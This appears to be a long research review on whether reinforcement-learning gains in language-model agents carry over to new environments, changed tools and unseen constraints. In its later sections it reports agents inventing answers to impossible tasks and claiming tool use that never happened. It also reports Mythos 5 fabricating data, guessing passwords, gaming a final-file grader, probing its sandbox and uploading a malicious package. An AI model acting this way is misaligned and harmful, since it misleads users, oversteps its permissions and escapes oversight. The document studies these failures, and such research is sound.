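In WebShop, training on easy tasks raised the score on hard ones by 60.1 points, 94% of the gain from training on hard tasks. The share was about as high in ALFWorld and BabyAI, but only 76% in TextCraft and 64% in SearchQA. The 3-billion-parameter model scored higher on hard TextCraft tasks after training on easy tasks than after training on hard ones (49.4 against 42.2). It had scored only 2.3 on the hard tasks before training, so most groups of attempts at them probably contained no success to learn from.

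A likely explanation is that untrained agents fail many hard tasks because they don't yet know which commands the environment accepts, what its pages look like or when to stop. Agents can learn these things almost as well from easy tasks as from hard ones. This would also explain why SearchQA gained least. Its agent can only search or answer, so it has little to learn about the interface, and the difficulty lies in the questions.

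A task that the untrained model rarely solved isn't necessarily long. *CrossEnv* (2026) describes a more direct test of length, in which agents trained on tasks of at most 14 tool calls and were tested on ones that needed 16 to 18 or 24 to 28. As training went on, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters passed a growing share of the checks on both sets, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model got worse on the longer tasks late in training. These scores give partial credit, so they don't show how many of the long tasks the agents finished.

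*Connect the Dots* (2026) reports similar results for an 8-billion-parameter model that solves several tasks in a row in one environment. The model improved on larger maps and longer sequences than it had trained on. In AppWorld, Chen and colleagues' larger agent also improved on the harder test, though less than on the normal one. Transfer to harder tasks therefore seems dependable, at least when the environment and interface stay the same and the model isn't too small.

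### From one environment to another

Xi and colleagues then trained an agent on all the tasks in one environment and tested it in all five. The table gives the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model, with held-in scores (those from the training environment) in bold. The last column is the average change over the four held-out environments, which were not used in training.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Held-out change |
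|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** | −3.2 |

The larger model gained an average of 41 points on held-in environments and 3.4 on held-out ones, while the 3-billion-parameter model gained 51 and 3.3. Most held-out scores rose, 15 of 20 for the larger model and 13 of 20 for the smaller one. But the changes ranged from a gain of 18.5 points to a loss of 18.3, so the average is a poor predictor for any particular pair of environments. A later version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, changed the abstract's description of the transfer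 from "weaker" to "unstable".

The best result was in shopping, where training in SearchQA raised the score from 28.6 to 47.1. In an example from the paper, the untrained agent pastes the entire request into the store's search box, gets a page of mostly irrelevant products and picks one from the wrong category. The agent trained in SearchQA searches for the key details and finds the right product among the results. Both environments require these search skills. The same training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score by only 7.7 points.

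How much an agent gained also depended on where it was tested. Gains were largest in BabyAI, where the four 7-billion-parameter agents trained elsewhere improved by an average of 10.6 points. Excluding BabyAI lowers the average held-out gain from 3.4 points to 1.7. For both model sizes, the average change was close to zero in SearchQA and slightly negative in ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues point out that these two environments give little feedback and accept only exact commands. ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", which doesn't help an agent work out what it did wrong.

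Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. TextCraft has only 100 test tasks and BabyAI 90, so even a 10-point change there might be within the margin of error, although running eight attempts per task makes the scores more precise than running one would. On WebShop, which has 200 test tasks, the margin of error for a change is at most about 9 points, so the two 18-point changes clearly exceed it. With only one trained agent per environment, chance variation in training adds to the uncertainty.

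### Why did BabyAI training hurt shopping?

The worst result was also in shopping, where training in BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. The score also fell, from 38.3 to 23.0, when the team trained an agent first in TextCraft and then in BabyAI, so the drop probably wasn't an accident of one training run.

Xi and colleagues blame BabyAI's interface, which lists the valid actions at every step. They argue that the agent comes to depend on this list, plans less for itself, and then fails to produce valid actions in environments without one. But their results for the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model don't fit this explanation well. After the same training, its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5, but its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, even though WebShop doesn't supply a list.

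Two students at Stanford tested the explanation in a course project. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model in BabyAI in two ways, either with the list at every step or with only a few general examples of the action format. Both methods raised the model's BabyAI score from 27.3% to about 32%. Without the list during testing, the model trained with it scored 27.3%, compared with 18.8% for the untrained model. In ALFWorld, the untrained model and both trained ones scored 1.3%, and adding a list there didn't help.

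This evidence is useful but limited. The project did one full training run for each version of the interface, and each model won only about one of the 80 games in the ALFWorld test. Scores that low had almost no room to fall, so the experiment couldn't have detected harm in ALFWorld. The experiment also left out WebShop and the 7-billion-parameter model, where the large loss occurred. The BabyAI results suggest that a model trained with the list can manage without it, at least in a familiar environment, but they don't explain why the larger model became worse at shopping.

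The students suggest another cause. A BabyAI task usually asks for one thing, and the best approach is to spot the named object and go straight to it. ALFWorld tasks require the agent to search several places, heat or cool an object, and remember what it has done. An agent that has learned to act on whatever is in view would do badly there. The explanation is plausible, and shopping also involves comparing several options before acting, but the students based it on reading the agent's attempts and did not test it.

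### A study that found losses

Liu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in four environments. The model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld at first, so they prepared two starting versions. One had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The other learned from expert demonstrations in SciWorld, mixed with a smaller number of the first version's attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained each version in one environment for 150 steps and repeated every experiment with three seeds. The table gives success rates averaged over the last four saved versions of each agent, with held-in scores in bold.

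| Starting version | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop practice | None | 25.8% | 34.4% | 12.5% | – |
| | ALFWorld | **73.0%** | 15.2% | 14.0% | – |
| | WebShop | 10.8% | **58.0%** | 12.8% | – |
| | Sokoban | 20.5% | 15.0% | **48.5%** | – |
| Demonstrations | None | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| | ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
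| | WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| | Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| | SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

Of the 18 held-out scores, 16 fell. The average loss was 9.5 points for the version with WebShop practice and 4.4 points for the version with demonstrations, while held-in scores rose by about 36 points on average for both. Another table in the paper gives lower WebShop scores for the two agents trained in ALFWorld, 10.8% and 17.8% instead of 15.2% and 30.5%. If the lower scores are correct, the losses were larger.

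A missing list of valid actions can't explain these losses, even if the agents had come to rely on one, because Liu and colleagues' harness listed the possible actions in all four environments.

The losses varied with the training environment, and Liu and colleagues looked for properties that might explain this. For the version with demonstrations, they ranked the four training environments by how well agents did elsewhere. SciWorld came first, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Two properties seemed to fit this order:

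| Trained in | Average length of a state | Average length of an attempt | Average held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 characters | 43.5 steps | −2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 characters | 44.0 steps | −3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 characters | 33.9 steps | −4.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 characters | 42.0 steps | −6.7 points |

State length measures roughly how much information the agent must sort through at each step, and attempt length measures roughly how hard the planning is, with every failed attempt counted as 50 steps. SciWorld and Sokoban are fairly high on both measures. WebShop has long pages but requires simpler plans, and ALFWorld has short descriptions. Realism didn't seem to matter, because ALFWorld simulates an ordinary home and yet did worse than Sokoban, an abstract puzzle.

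The team also tested whether agents lose more elsewhere because they learn more in training, by training the Sokoban agent for twice as long. Its held-in gain rose from 36 points to 68, more than the ALFWorld agent's 61, but it still lost less on held-out environments, an average of 4.7 points compared with the ALFWorld agent's 6.7.

Liu and colleagues call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive" because they had only four environments. Many other pairs of properties would fit a ranking of four equally well. Three of the environments also have almost the same average attempt length (42 to 44 steps), and that length mostly reflects how often the starting model failed. The amount of information has somewhat better support, because the team also added irrelevant details to the states during training, and held-out scores generally improved.

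### Why one study found small gains and the other losses

The two studies share two environments, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives changes in points.

| Training and test | Xi, 3 billion | Xi, 7 billion | Liu, WebShop practice | Liu, demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in WebShop, tested in ALFWorld | +9.9 | −2.4 | −15.0 | −4.9 |
| Trained in ALFWorld, tested in WebShop | +6.6 | +5.7 | −19.2 | −7.8 |

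The choice of environments can't fully explain the disagreement, because the results differ even for the same pair. The model each study started with probably matters most. Xi and colleagues began with general-purpose models that had no special training in any of the five environments. Liu and colleagues' models had just trained in some of the environments that later served as held-out tests. For example, the 20 steps in WebShop had raised success there from almost nothing to 34.4%, and training in ALFWorld or Sokoban then more than halved it. The model was losing a skill it had just learned, which is different from failing to improve in an unfamiliar environment.

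But this kind of forgetting can't explain all the losses. Seven of the 18 held-out scores come from environments that the starting version had never been trained in. Five of those also fell, by 2 to 15 points, and the other two rose slightly.

The studies also used different model families. Hu and colleagues' experiment suggests that the choice of family can make a small effect positive or negative, although in their case the Llama model was the one that gained. Neither agent study trained both families in the same environments, so we can't separate the effect of the family from that of the starting version.

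Some of the remaining difference comes from BabyAI, where nearly any training helped. It raises Xi and colleagues' average, and Liu and colleagues had no environment like it. In both studies, though, the average held-out change was far smaller than the held-in gain.

Other small experiments had similar results. *State2State* reports limited transfer from reinforcement learning in SciWorld to ALFWorld, even though both environments involve finding and handling objects in a set of rooms. In the *ComputerSD* experiment with desktop tasks, training with an outcome reward alone left success in untrained categories roughly unchanged.

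### Do larger models transfer better?

Evidence from larger models is more encouraging but less controlled. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion are active at a time. The 363 training tasks covered office documents, calendars, file systems, web browsing and other computer work, but no software engineering. The researchers first trained the model to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

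| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks from the training collection | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon, tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| tau2-bench, customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL, function calling | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The average gain on the five outside benchmarks was 5.4 points, almost a third of the gain on tasks like those in training. In Xi and colleagues' study, that fraction was less than a tenth. The 5.8-point gain in software repair is the most interesting because the domain is new and the gain exceeds the margin of error, which is about 4 points with 731 tasks. The Terminal-Bench gain is only two or three tasks. The Toolathlon result is a weaker test of transfer to new environments because the training tasks reused some of that benchmark's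 tools.

Size is only one possible reason for the better transfer. The training tasks also came from 27 categories instead of a single environment, and that variety may have mattered more. The experiment shows that training on office work can improve an agent's coding, but Mehta and colleagues compare the finished model only with the original, so the gain could come from the imitation stage, reinforcement learning or both. They also ran the full training only once.

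*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports broad transfer in a 35-billion-parameter model, but for a different skill: predicting what an environment will return after an action, much like the simulator that replaced real websites in DynaWeb. Reinforcement learning on command-line sessions alone raised the model's score by 14.2 points on such sessions, 11.5 on coding environments, 11.8 on search and 5.0 on other tools. The gains outside the command line appeared within the first ten training steps. The model may have been partly learning how to make such predictions at all, since it had no earlier training in them. Better prediction could help an agent plan, but the experiment didn't test whether the model acted better.

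### How agents fail in unfamiliar environments

Mehta and colleagues also found that, on SWE-Bench Pro, their model ran a formal test of its repair in 73.3% of attempts after training, up from 37.5% before. The share of information it looked up more than once fell from 22.5% to 14.3%. Training didn't directly reward either change, and both are useful outside office work.

The smaller agents in Xi and colleagues' study often lacked these habits when they moved to a new environment. The team used GPT-5-mini to sort failed attempts into eight categories, so the figures depend on how accurately it classified them. In WebShop, losing track of earlier steps or results accounted for 4.3% of failures for agents trained there and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. Agents trained elsewhere also fail much more often, so the gap is even wider as a share of all attempts. WebShop returns long pages of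 listings, and agents that hadn't trained there seemed unable to keep track of the relevant details.

Agents also got stuck repeating themselves. In one SearchQA example, an agent trained in SearchQA and one trained in ALFWorld both fail to find the answer at first. The SearchQA agent makes its query more specific and eventually succeeds. The ALFWorld agent keeps issuing nearly identical searches and giving the same answer until it fails. ALFWorld's household tasks never require refining a query, so training on them didn't reward that skill.

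Some problems made up a similar share of failures whether or not agents had trained in the environment. In every setting, more than 10% of failures came from overconfident agents that didn't check an answer or a completed step. In SearchQA, guessing or inventing an answer instead of searching accounted for 23.8% of failures among agents trained there and 21.2% among agents trained elsewhere. An outcome reward doesn't directly discourage guessing or skipping checks.

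In one ALFWorld attempt from the Stanford project, an agent trained in BabyAI showed several of these failures. It had to heat an apple and put it in the bin. It went straight to the fridge, which contained bread, lettuce and a potato, and took the potato instead of looking elsewhere for an apple. By turn 26 it was still trying to put the potato in the microwave or cool it in "refrigerator 1", although no object had that name. Each time, ALFWorld returned the message that nothing had happened.

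## What happens when the tools, rules or limits change?

An agent can also fail in a familiar environment if a developer renames a tool or a user adds a rule. In one study, an agent trained with reinforcement learning coped well with new tool names, changed calculations and errors that suggested what to do next. It did much worse when it had to use the tools in a different order. When a task became impossible, it often made up an answer.

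### Twelve tools, one change at a time

For this OpenAgent study, Lv and colleagues built a simulated map service with 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. They replaced the places' names and phone numbers with random strings so that no model could answer from memory. Three of the tools form a circle, with one turning a phone number into a name, another a name into coordinates, and the third coordinates into a phone number. An agent that has a name and needs the phone number must make two calls. The other tools give a place's district or category, the distance between two points, or a discounted ticket price.

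Lv and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B to imitate correct solutions (supervised learning) and another with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using 6,050 tasks. The GRPO reward was 0.8 for a correct answer plus 0.2 for the correct format. On 880 test tasks about other places, the untrained model got 29.3% right, the supervised agent 82.3% and the reinforcement learning agent 91.4%. Lv and colleagues describe both agents as nearly perfect, which overstates the supervised agent's result.

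They then made changes that neither agent had encountered in training. When a change affected only one tool, they repeated the test with two or three different tools, and the table gives the average.

| Change | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| A synonym for a tool's name | 27.2% | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| A random code for a tool's name | 22.4% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
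| A new description that rules out a familiar tool | 20.8% | 49.8% | 68.7% |
| A different discount in a price tool | 29.2% | 72.7% | 92.4% |
| An error that names a replacement tool | 23.1% | 57.3% | 89.1% |
| An error with no advice | 22.2% | 55.3% | 67.7% |
| An empty result with no error | 19.8% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| A long, rambling request | 14.0% | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| Medical tools instead of map tools | 26.8% | 59.2% | 87.8% |
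| Tools that depend on each other in reverse order | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |

Many of the 880 tasks don't need the changed tool, so these averages understate how much performance drops on the tasks that do. Gaps of less than about 5 points between two agents could be due to chance.

### New names and forbidden tools

Renaming a tool hardly affected the reinforcement learning agent, even when the new name was a meaningless code such as "Tool_c3d8" and only the description explained what the tool did. The supervised agent often kept using the old name. In one attempt, it got an error because it called "search_map_coordinates" after the tool had been renamed "search_for_map_coordinates". It then made up coordinates for the place and used them to calculate a distance.

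A harder test kept a tool's familiar name but changed its description. For example, the adult ticket tool now calculated only a service fee, and a new tool with an unfamiliar name gave the ticket price. The supervised agent called the old price tool at a rate of 23.4%, compared with 4.8% for the reinforcement learning agent. But the reinforcement learning agent got only 64.3% of the tasks right in this test. It also made fewer calls per task than usual (2.41 instead of 2.68), which suggests that it sometimes avoided the old tool without calling the new one.

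An agent can read a tool's new description and still fail to act on it sensibly. In one failed attempt, the distance tool, according to its new description, returned only a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, for testing the connection. The agent mentioned this, then called the tool with those cities' coordinates and gave the result as the distance between two other places.

Lv and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning penalises wrong calls and so forces the agent to read descriptions instead of memorising names. But the names and descriptions never changed during training, so an agent that had memorised them would have earned the same reward. Reinforcement learning may instead have altered the model less and preserved more of its original reading ability. The study doesn't test either explanation.

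The supervised agent's weakness also came largely from its demonstrations, which contained no surprises. The team made a second set in which 30% of the demonstrations included a renamed tool, an unexpected result or an impossible task. When the description ruled out the familiar price tool, the supervised agent trained on this second set lost 4.1% of its normal score, compared with 50.4% for the one trained on the original set and 29.6% for the reinforcement learning agent. Varied demonstrations therefore mattered more in this test than the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning.

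### Changed calculations and helpful errors

In training, the adult ticket tool returned half the full price, so an agent had to divide by 0.5 to recover the full price. In the test, the tool returned a tenth of the full price, and its description gave the new figure. The reinforcement learning agent did as well as before, while the supervised agent lost about 13 points with this tool. In one attempt, the supervised agent received a price of 18.8 and wrote that it was dividing by 0.1, which gives 188, but it answered "94.0 (188)". Dividing 18.8 by 0.2, the factor for child tickets in training, gives 94.

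The largest difference between the two agents came when a tool stopped working and the error message named a replacement. To measure how quickly an agent adapted, Lv and colleagues used the score

e^−(n − 1)

where n is the number of calls to the tool that no longer works. An agent that switches after one failure scores 1, and an agent that calls the broken tool three times scores 0.14.

| Error message | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
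|---|---|---|---|
| Names a replacement tool | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| Gives no advice | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.37 |

The untrained model followed advice in error messages. Supervised training nearly eliminated this behavior, while reinforcement learning preserved it. When an error message contained no advice, the reinforcement learning agent was less likely than the untrained model to try another tool, but it still solved far more tasks because it was much better at everything else.

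Lv and colleagues suggest that the supervised agent learned to ignore feedback because every observation in its demonstrations confirmed that the last call had worked. In one example that fits this explanation well, the distance tool returned an error explaining that a setting called "mode" now had to be 3. The reinforcement learning agent repeated the call with the new value. The supervised agent wrongly decided that the change concerned which of the two points was the main one, and looked up an unrelated phone number.

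To check whether these patterns were specific to the simulation, the team replaced the distance tool with a real driving-distance service from the Chinese map company Amap and trained both agents again. The same patterns appeared.

### The same tools in a different order

Both agents failed badly when Lv and colleagues reversed the circle of tools, so that a name led to a phone number instead of to coordinates. The tool descriptions explained the new order, but both agents often kept following the old one. The reinforcement learning agent's score fell by more than half, to 43.6%, and its lead over the supervised agent was small enough to be due to chance. Varied demonstrations seem to have helped here too, but it is hard to know how much. The paper gives the supervised agent's original drop in score as 28.0% in one place, but its detailed results imply 51.8%.

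The reinforcement learning agent did better in the test with medical tools, where it scored 87.8%. That test changed the subject of every request and the name of every tool, but each medical tool did the job of one map tool and the order of steps stayed the same. So the agent could handle an entirely new vocabulary, but did badly when the sequence of steps changed, even if the vocabulary was familiar. This may partly explain why gains carried over so poorly from one practice environment to another, since a household, a store and a puzzle all require different sequences of steps.

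Reinforcement learning made the agent more robust to some changes, but not to wordy questions. When the team surrounded a simple question with several sentences of polite chatter, the reinforcement learning agent lost 30 points and the supervised agent lost 7. Users write like this, so the weakness could matter more in practice than the agent's ability to handle renamed tools.

### Does longer training make an agent brittle?

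Lv and colleagues report that robustness declined as training continued. The table shows the reinforcement learning agent's results over its 280 training steps. The figures in brackets are the share of its normal score that it kept after each change.

| Training steps | No change | Familiar tool ruled out | Reversed order | Medical tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 54.0% | 48.2% (89%) | 37.4% (69%) | 45.1% (84%) |
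| 80 | 73.6% | 63.2% (86%) | 41.3% (56%) | 56.8% (77%) |
| 160 | 81.8% | 66.0% (81%) | 44.7% (55%) | 73.5% (90%) |
| 280 | 91.4% | 68.7% (75%) | 43.6% (48%) | 87.8% (96%) |

As training continued, the agent kept a smaller share of its normal score in two of these tests and a larger share in the medical one. Its absolute scores mostly rose, so a developer who expects tools to change would usually still prefer the final version to an early one. With the reversed order, however, the agent's score barely rose after step 80, while its normal score rose by 18 points.

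In a few cases, longer training made the agent worse. When the distance tool required a new value for "mode", success fell from 78.5% at step 160 to 68.5% at step 280. The agent also became less likely to look for an alternative after an unexplained error from the adult ticket tool. Its score for adapting fell from 0.38 at step 80 to 0.15 at the end of training.

### Inventing an answer

In another test, the team made tasks impossible by either deleting necessary information from the request or disabling a tool that had no substitute. The right response was to tell the user that the task couldn't be done. The untrained model did this in 12.2% of the tasks with a disabled tool, and the supervised agent in 0.2%. The reinforcement learning agent sometimes refused, but often gave an answer anyway.

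When the distance tool was unavailable, the two trained agents failed in different ways. The supervised agent claimed to have used the tool and reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres. The reinforcement learning agent said the tool was unavailable, proposed assuming a distance of about 10,000 metres "for the sake of this exercise", and gave that as its answer. In another attempt at the same task, it correctly answered that it couldn't calculate the distance.

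Lv and colleagues call this forced completion and attribute it to the reward. Every training task had a solution, so the agent never gained anything by giving up. The reward formula supports this explanation. A correctly formatted refusal earns 0.2, the same as a wrong guess in the correct format. A correctly formatted guess with probability q of being right earns 0.2 + 0.8q on average, so on average guessing never earns less than refusing. If six of eight attempts at a task succeed, one guesses wrong and one refuses, GRPO gives the wrong guess and the refusal the same advantage of −1.73. Training would then make refusal less likely, even when it was honest.

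However, the supervised agent never received a reward and refused even less often, so an outcome reward can't be the only cause of forced completion. Both agents had trained only on solvable tasks, and the team's varied demonstrations suggest that this may be a cause. These demonstrations raised the supervised agent's refusal rate from 0.2% to 99.6%. They included examples in which a tool failed permanently and the agent stopped, which raised the rate to 99.2% on their own. Demonstrations with only renamed tools or only recoverable errors left it at about 2%.

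That remedy shows that a model of this size can learn to refuse from demonstrations. Lv and colleagues didn't try training the reinforcement learning agent on impossible tasks and rewarding it for stopping, so their explanation of its behaviour is plausible but untested.

### Rewarding a justified refusal

Such a reward is harder to design than it sounds. Suppose that an agent earns 1 for solving a possible task or refusing an impossible one, and 0 otherwise. After an error, it puts the chance that the task is impossible at p, and it would succeed with probability q if the task were possible. Refusing earns p on average and continuing earns (1 − p) × q, so refusing pays whenever

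p > q ÷ (1 + q)

The agent should refuse an easy task (q = 0.9) once p is above 47%, and a hard task (q = 0.1) once p is above 9%. An agent that maximises this reward would therefore give up on hard tasks that are very probably possible. A smaller reward for refusal would make it more persistent but also more willing to guess.

Anthropic has tried something similar with much larger models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes taking an ordinary training environment and adding a legitimate obstacle that makes the task impossible. The model earns a reward only if it accepts failure and does not try to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Claude Mythos 5 with a few early environments of this general kind, which it calls alignment environments, and one version without them. Weak evidence suggested that the environments made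 the model lazier, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so the company released that one. It now considers the decision a mistake and no longer thinks that these environments were a particular cause of laziness.

A later experiment provides some evidence that training on impossible tasks helps. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from the middle of its reinforcement learning and continued training it with a broader set of alignment environments. It then tested for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. A judge model scored attempts from 1 (best) to 10. The average was about 5.2 at the halfway point, 2.8 after training with the broader set and 4.1 for the released model. This suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model to respect limits. However, the broader set covered more than impossible tasks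 and the test didn't measure refusals, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding refusal.

Anthropic also found forced completion during the training of Mythos 5. In some computer-use tasks, a flaw in the environment made the intended solution unavailable. The model fabricated data, guessed passwords or reset other accounts, and justified this by reasoning that the website was only a simulation. This happened in about 0.025% of training episodes. The model also made the opposite error, inventing an excuse to give up, in 18.6% of the episodes that Anthropic's classifier flagged for biased reasoning. A reward for refusal therefore also has to discourage such excuses.

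### Constraints the model has never seen

The clearest evidence on whether models can learn to obey unfamiliar constraints comes from single replies rather than agents. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) points out that many models do well on IFEval, a popular test with only 25 kinds of constraint, such as a maximum number of sentences. The paper introduces IFBench, a test with 300 prompts and 58 other kinds of constraint, such as writing two declarative sentences for every question. A short program checks each constraint.

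They then used GRPO to train Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, on the IFEval constraints and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, constraints used in training | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| IFBench, unseen constraints | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| AlpacaEval, general quality of answers | 33.5% | 21.3% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 84.3% | 83.2% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 68.7% | 66.4% |

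The 19-point gain on unseen constraints far exceeds the margin of error of about 8 points, so the model learned something more general than 54 separate rules. It still failed more than half the time, and transfer was uneven. Success rose from 7.0% to 48.1% on constraints about individual words, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on counting constraints.

Changing only a numerical limit can hurt a model's performance. Pyatkin and colleagues trained one model with limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it with limits of 1 to 20. It did worse than a model trained on the test range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test values did about as well as the one trained on the test range, and often better.

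General answer quality fell because the training reward depended only on whether an answer met the constraints, not on whether it was any good. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, models trained this way tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. An agent rewarded only for finishing its task has the opposite incentive, to finish the task and neglect the rule. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a reward for overall quality.

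These results don't transfer directly to agents. A program can check every IFBench constraint by reading the final text, but the final state of a database may not show whether an agent asked before paying or avoided a forbidden tool. Mythos 5 sometimes exploited this in training. In one episode, it recognised that force-quitting a program technically broke the instructions, but reasoned that only the final file would be graded. Such excuses accounted for 42.1% of the episodes flagged for biased reasoning, or roughly 1% of all training episodes.

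### Counting violations separately

In tau2-bench and AppWorld, an attempt can fail because the agent broke a rule or because it couldn't find the right function, and the overall success score doesn't distinguish between the two. A developer could therefore raise the score by making the agent more capable, even if it broke rules just as often. Counting violations separately would show whether this had happened.

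Some companies now do so in their own tests. OpenAI counted unintended outcomes, such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely, and found 89% fewer with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, models faced a difficult or impossible task without the usual safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its limits in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the restricted space in which they run. Mythos 5 tried to get past this boundary in 59% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in none. Developers can evidently reduce such behaviour greatly from one model to the next, at least in these tests. But each new model differs from the last in many ways, so the comparisons don't show which change was responsible.

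Released models still have related problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that both models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models pursued cybersecurity exercises recklessly and broke into real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. When Anthropic reran parts of the attempt with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on and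 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Neither company isolates outcome-based training as the cause. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning behind the Mythos 5 incident, and milder forms of it did not become more common as reinforcement learning went on.

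## Which training choices make transfer more likely?

Training in many varied environments has the best evidence for improving transfer. Other choices, such as adding irrelevant text to what the agent sees, mostly reduce the harm that training does to performance on other tasks. Much of the evidence comes from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The most careful experiment included models with up to 27 billion, but it used imitation learning because reinforcement learning would have cost too much.

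### Hundreds or thousands of environments

Writing thousands of environments by hand would be too expensive, so developers have language models build them. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu et al., 2026) built 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools this way. Each environment began with a theme, such as the published description of a real tool server. One agent searched the web for matching data and arranged it in a database. A second agent wrote tools to read and change the database, plus tests for each tool. A tool had to pass more than half of its tests to be kept.

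Language models also wrote the tasks, in two ways. For some, a program picked a chain of tools in which one tool's output could feed the next, and a model wrote a request that the chain would fulfil. For others, a model wrote a request and then a complete program, with loops and conditions, to carry it out. An agent tried each task five times, and the team kept only the tasks it solved at least twice.

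The team used these tasks to train Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate 40,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model, then used GRPO on 5,000 tasks. To measure the effect of variety, they trained with 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments. The average score on four parts of MCPMark, BFCL and tau2-bench rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with most of the rise coming from the first 500 environments.

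The 20-point rise overstates the effect of variety. The score for zero environments matches that of the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, so the rise also includes the gains from imitation and reinforcement learning. A fairer baseline would be a model with the same amount of training in a handful of environments. The paper also doesn't report whether the number of tasks stayed the same. If each environment came with its own tasks, agents trained in more environments also trained on more tasks. Half of the rise in the average comes from a single test, BFCL's web search questions, where the score went from 7% to 47%.

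Training with this much variety still lowered scores on BFCL's simplest function calls, from 90.2% to 83.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 90.0% to 82.3% for the larger one. Practice on long tasks apparently made both models slightly worse at short ones.

*ToolVerse* (Zhou, Yue and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem with the baseline by comparing training on 100 environments with training on 422. On BFCL multi-turn, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.9% untrained, 35.0% with 100 environments and 37.5% with all 422. On tau2-bench, it scored 27.9%, 27.3% and 32.4%. The first 100 environments therefore produced most of the gain on BFCL but none of the gain on tau2-bench.

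These differences are small. With 800 tasks, the margin of error for the BFCL comparison would be about 5 points for single runs, and the team's four runs per test narrow it only somewhat. The number of tasks may have differed here too, because the team kept at most ten per environment. After each turn, a program checked whether the agent had made the tool calls in a reference solution, so the reward was not purely an outcome reward.

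More environments don't guarantee better results. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used only 85 environments, with 1,622 attempts for imitation and 953 for reinforcement learning. In Szot and colleagues' comparison of published results at Apple, this training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 33.5% to 48.5% on BFCL multi-turn. Agent World Model, the collection of 1,000 environments that Rufus-Air was trained in, raised the same model only to 40.8%.

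Xu and colleagues argue that most artificial requests read like lists of instructions, with every step spelled out. To make requests sound natural, their program shortens them, replaces exact names with references to earlier messages, and leaves out steps that the agent can infer. The more natural requests may explain some of their advantage, but the two projects also differ in their training methods and demonstrations.

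Comparisons between papers are unreliable. On BFCL multi-turn, the untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores 28.9% in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, 35.4% in those by Dong and colleagues and 41.3% in the comparison by Szot and colleagues. That 12-point range is larger than most of the gains from training.

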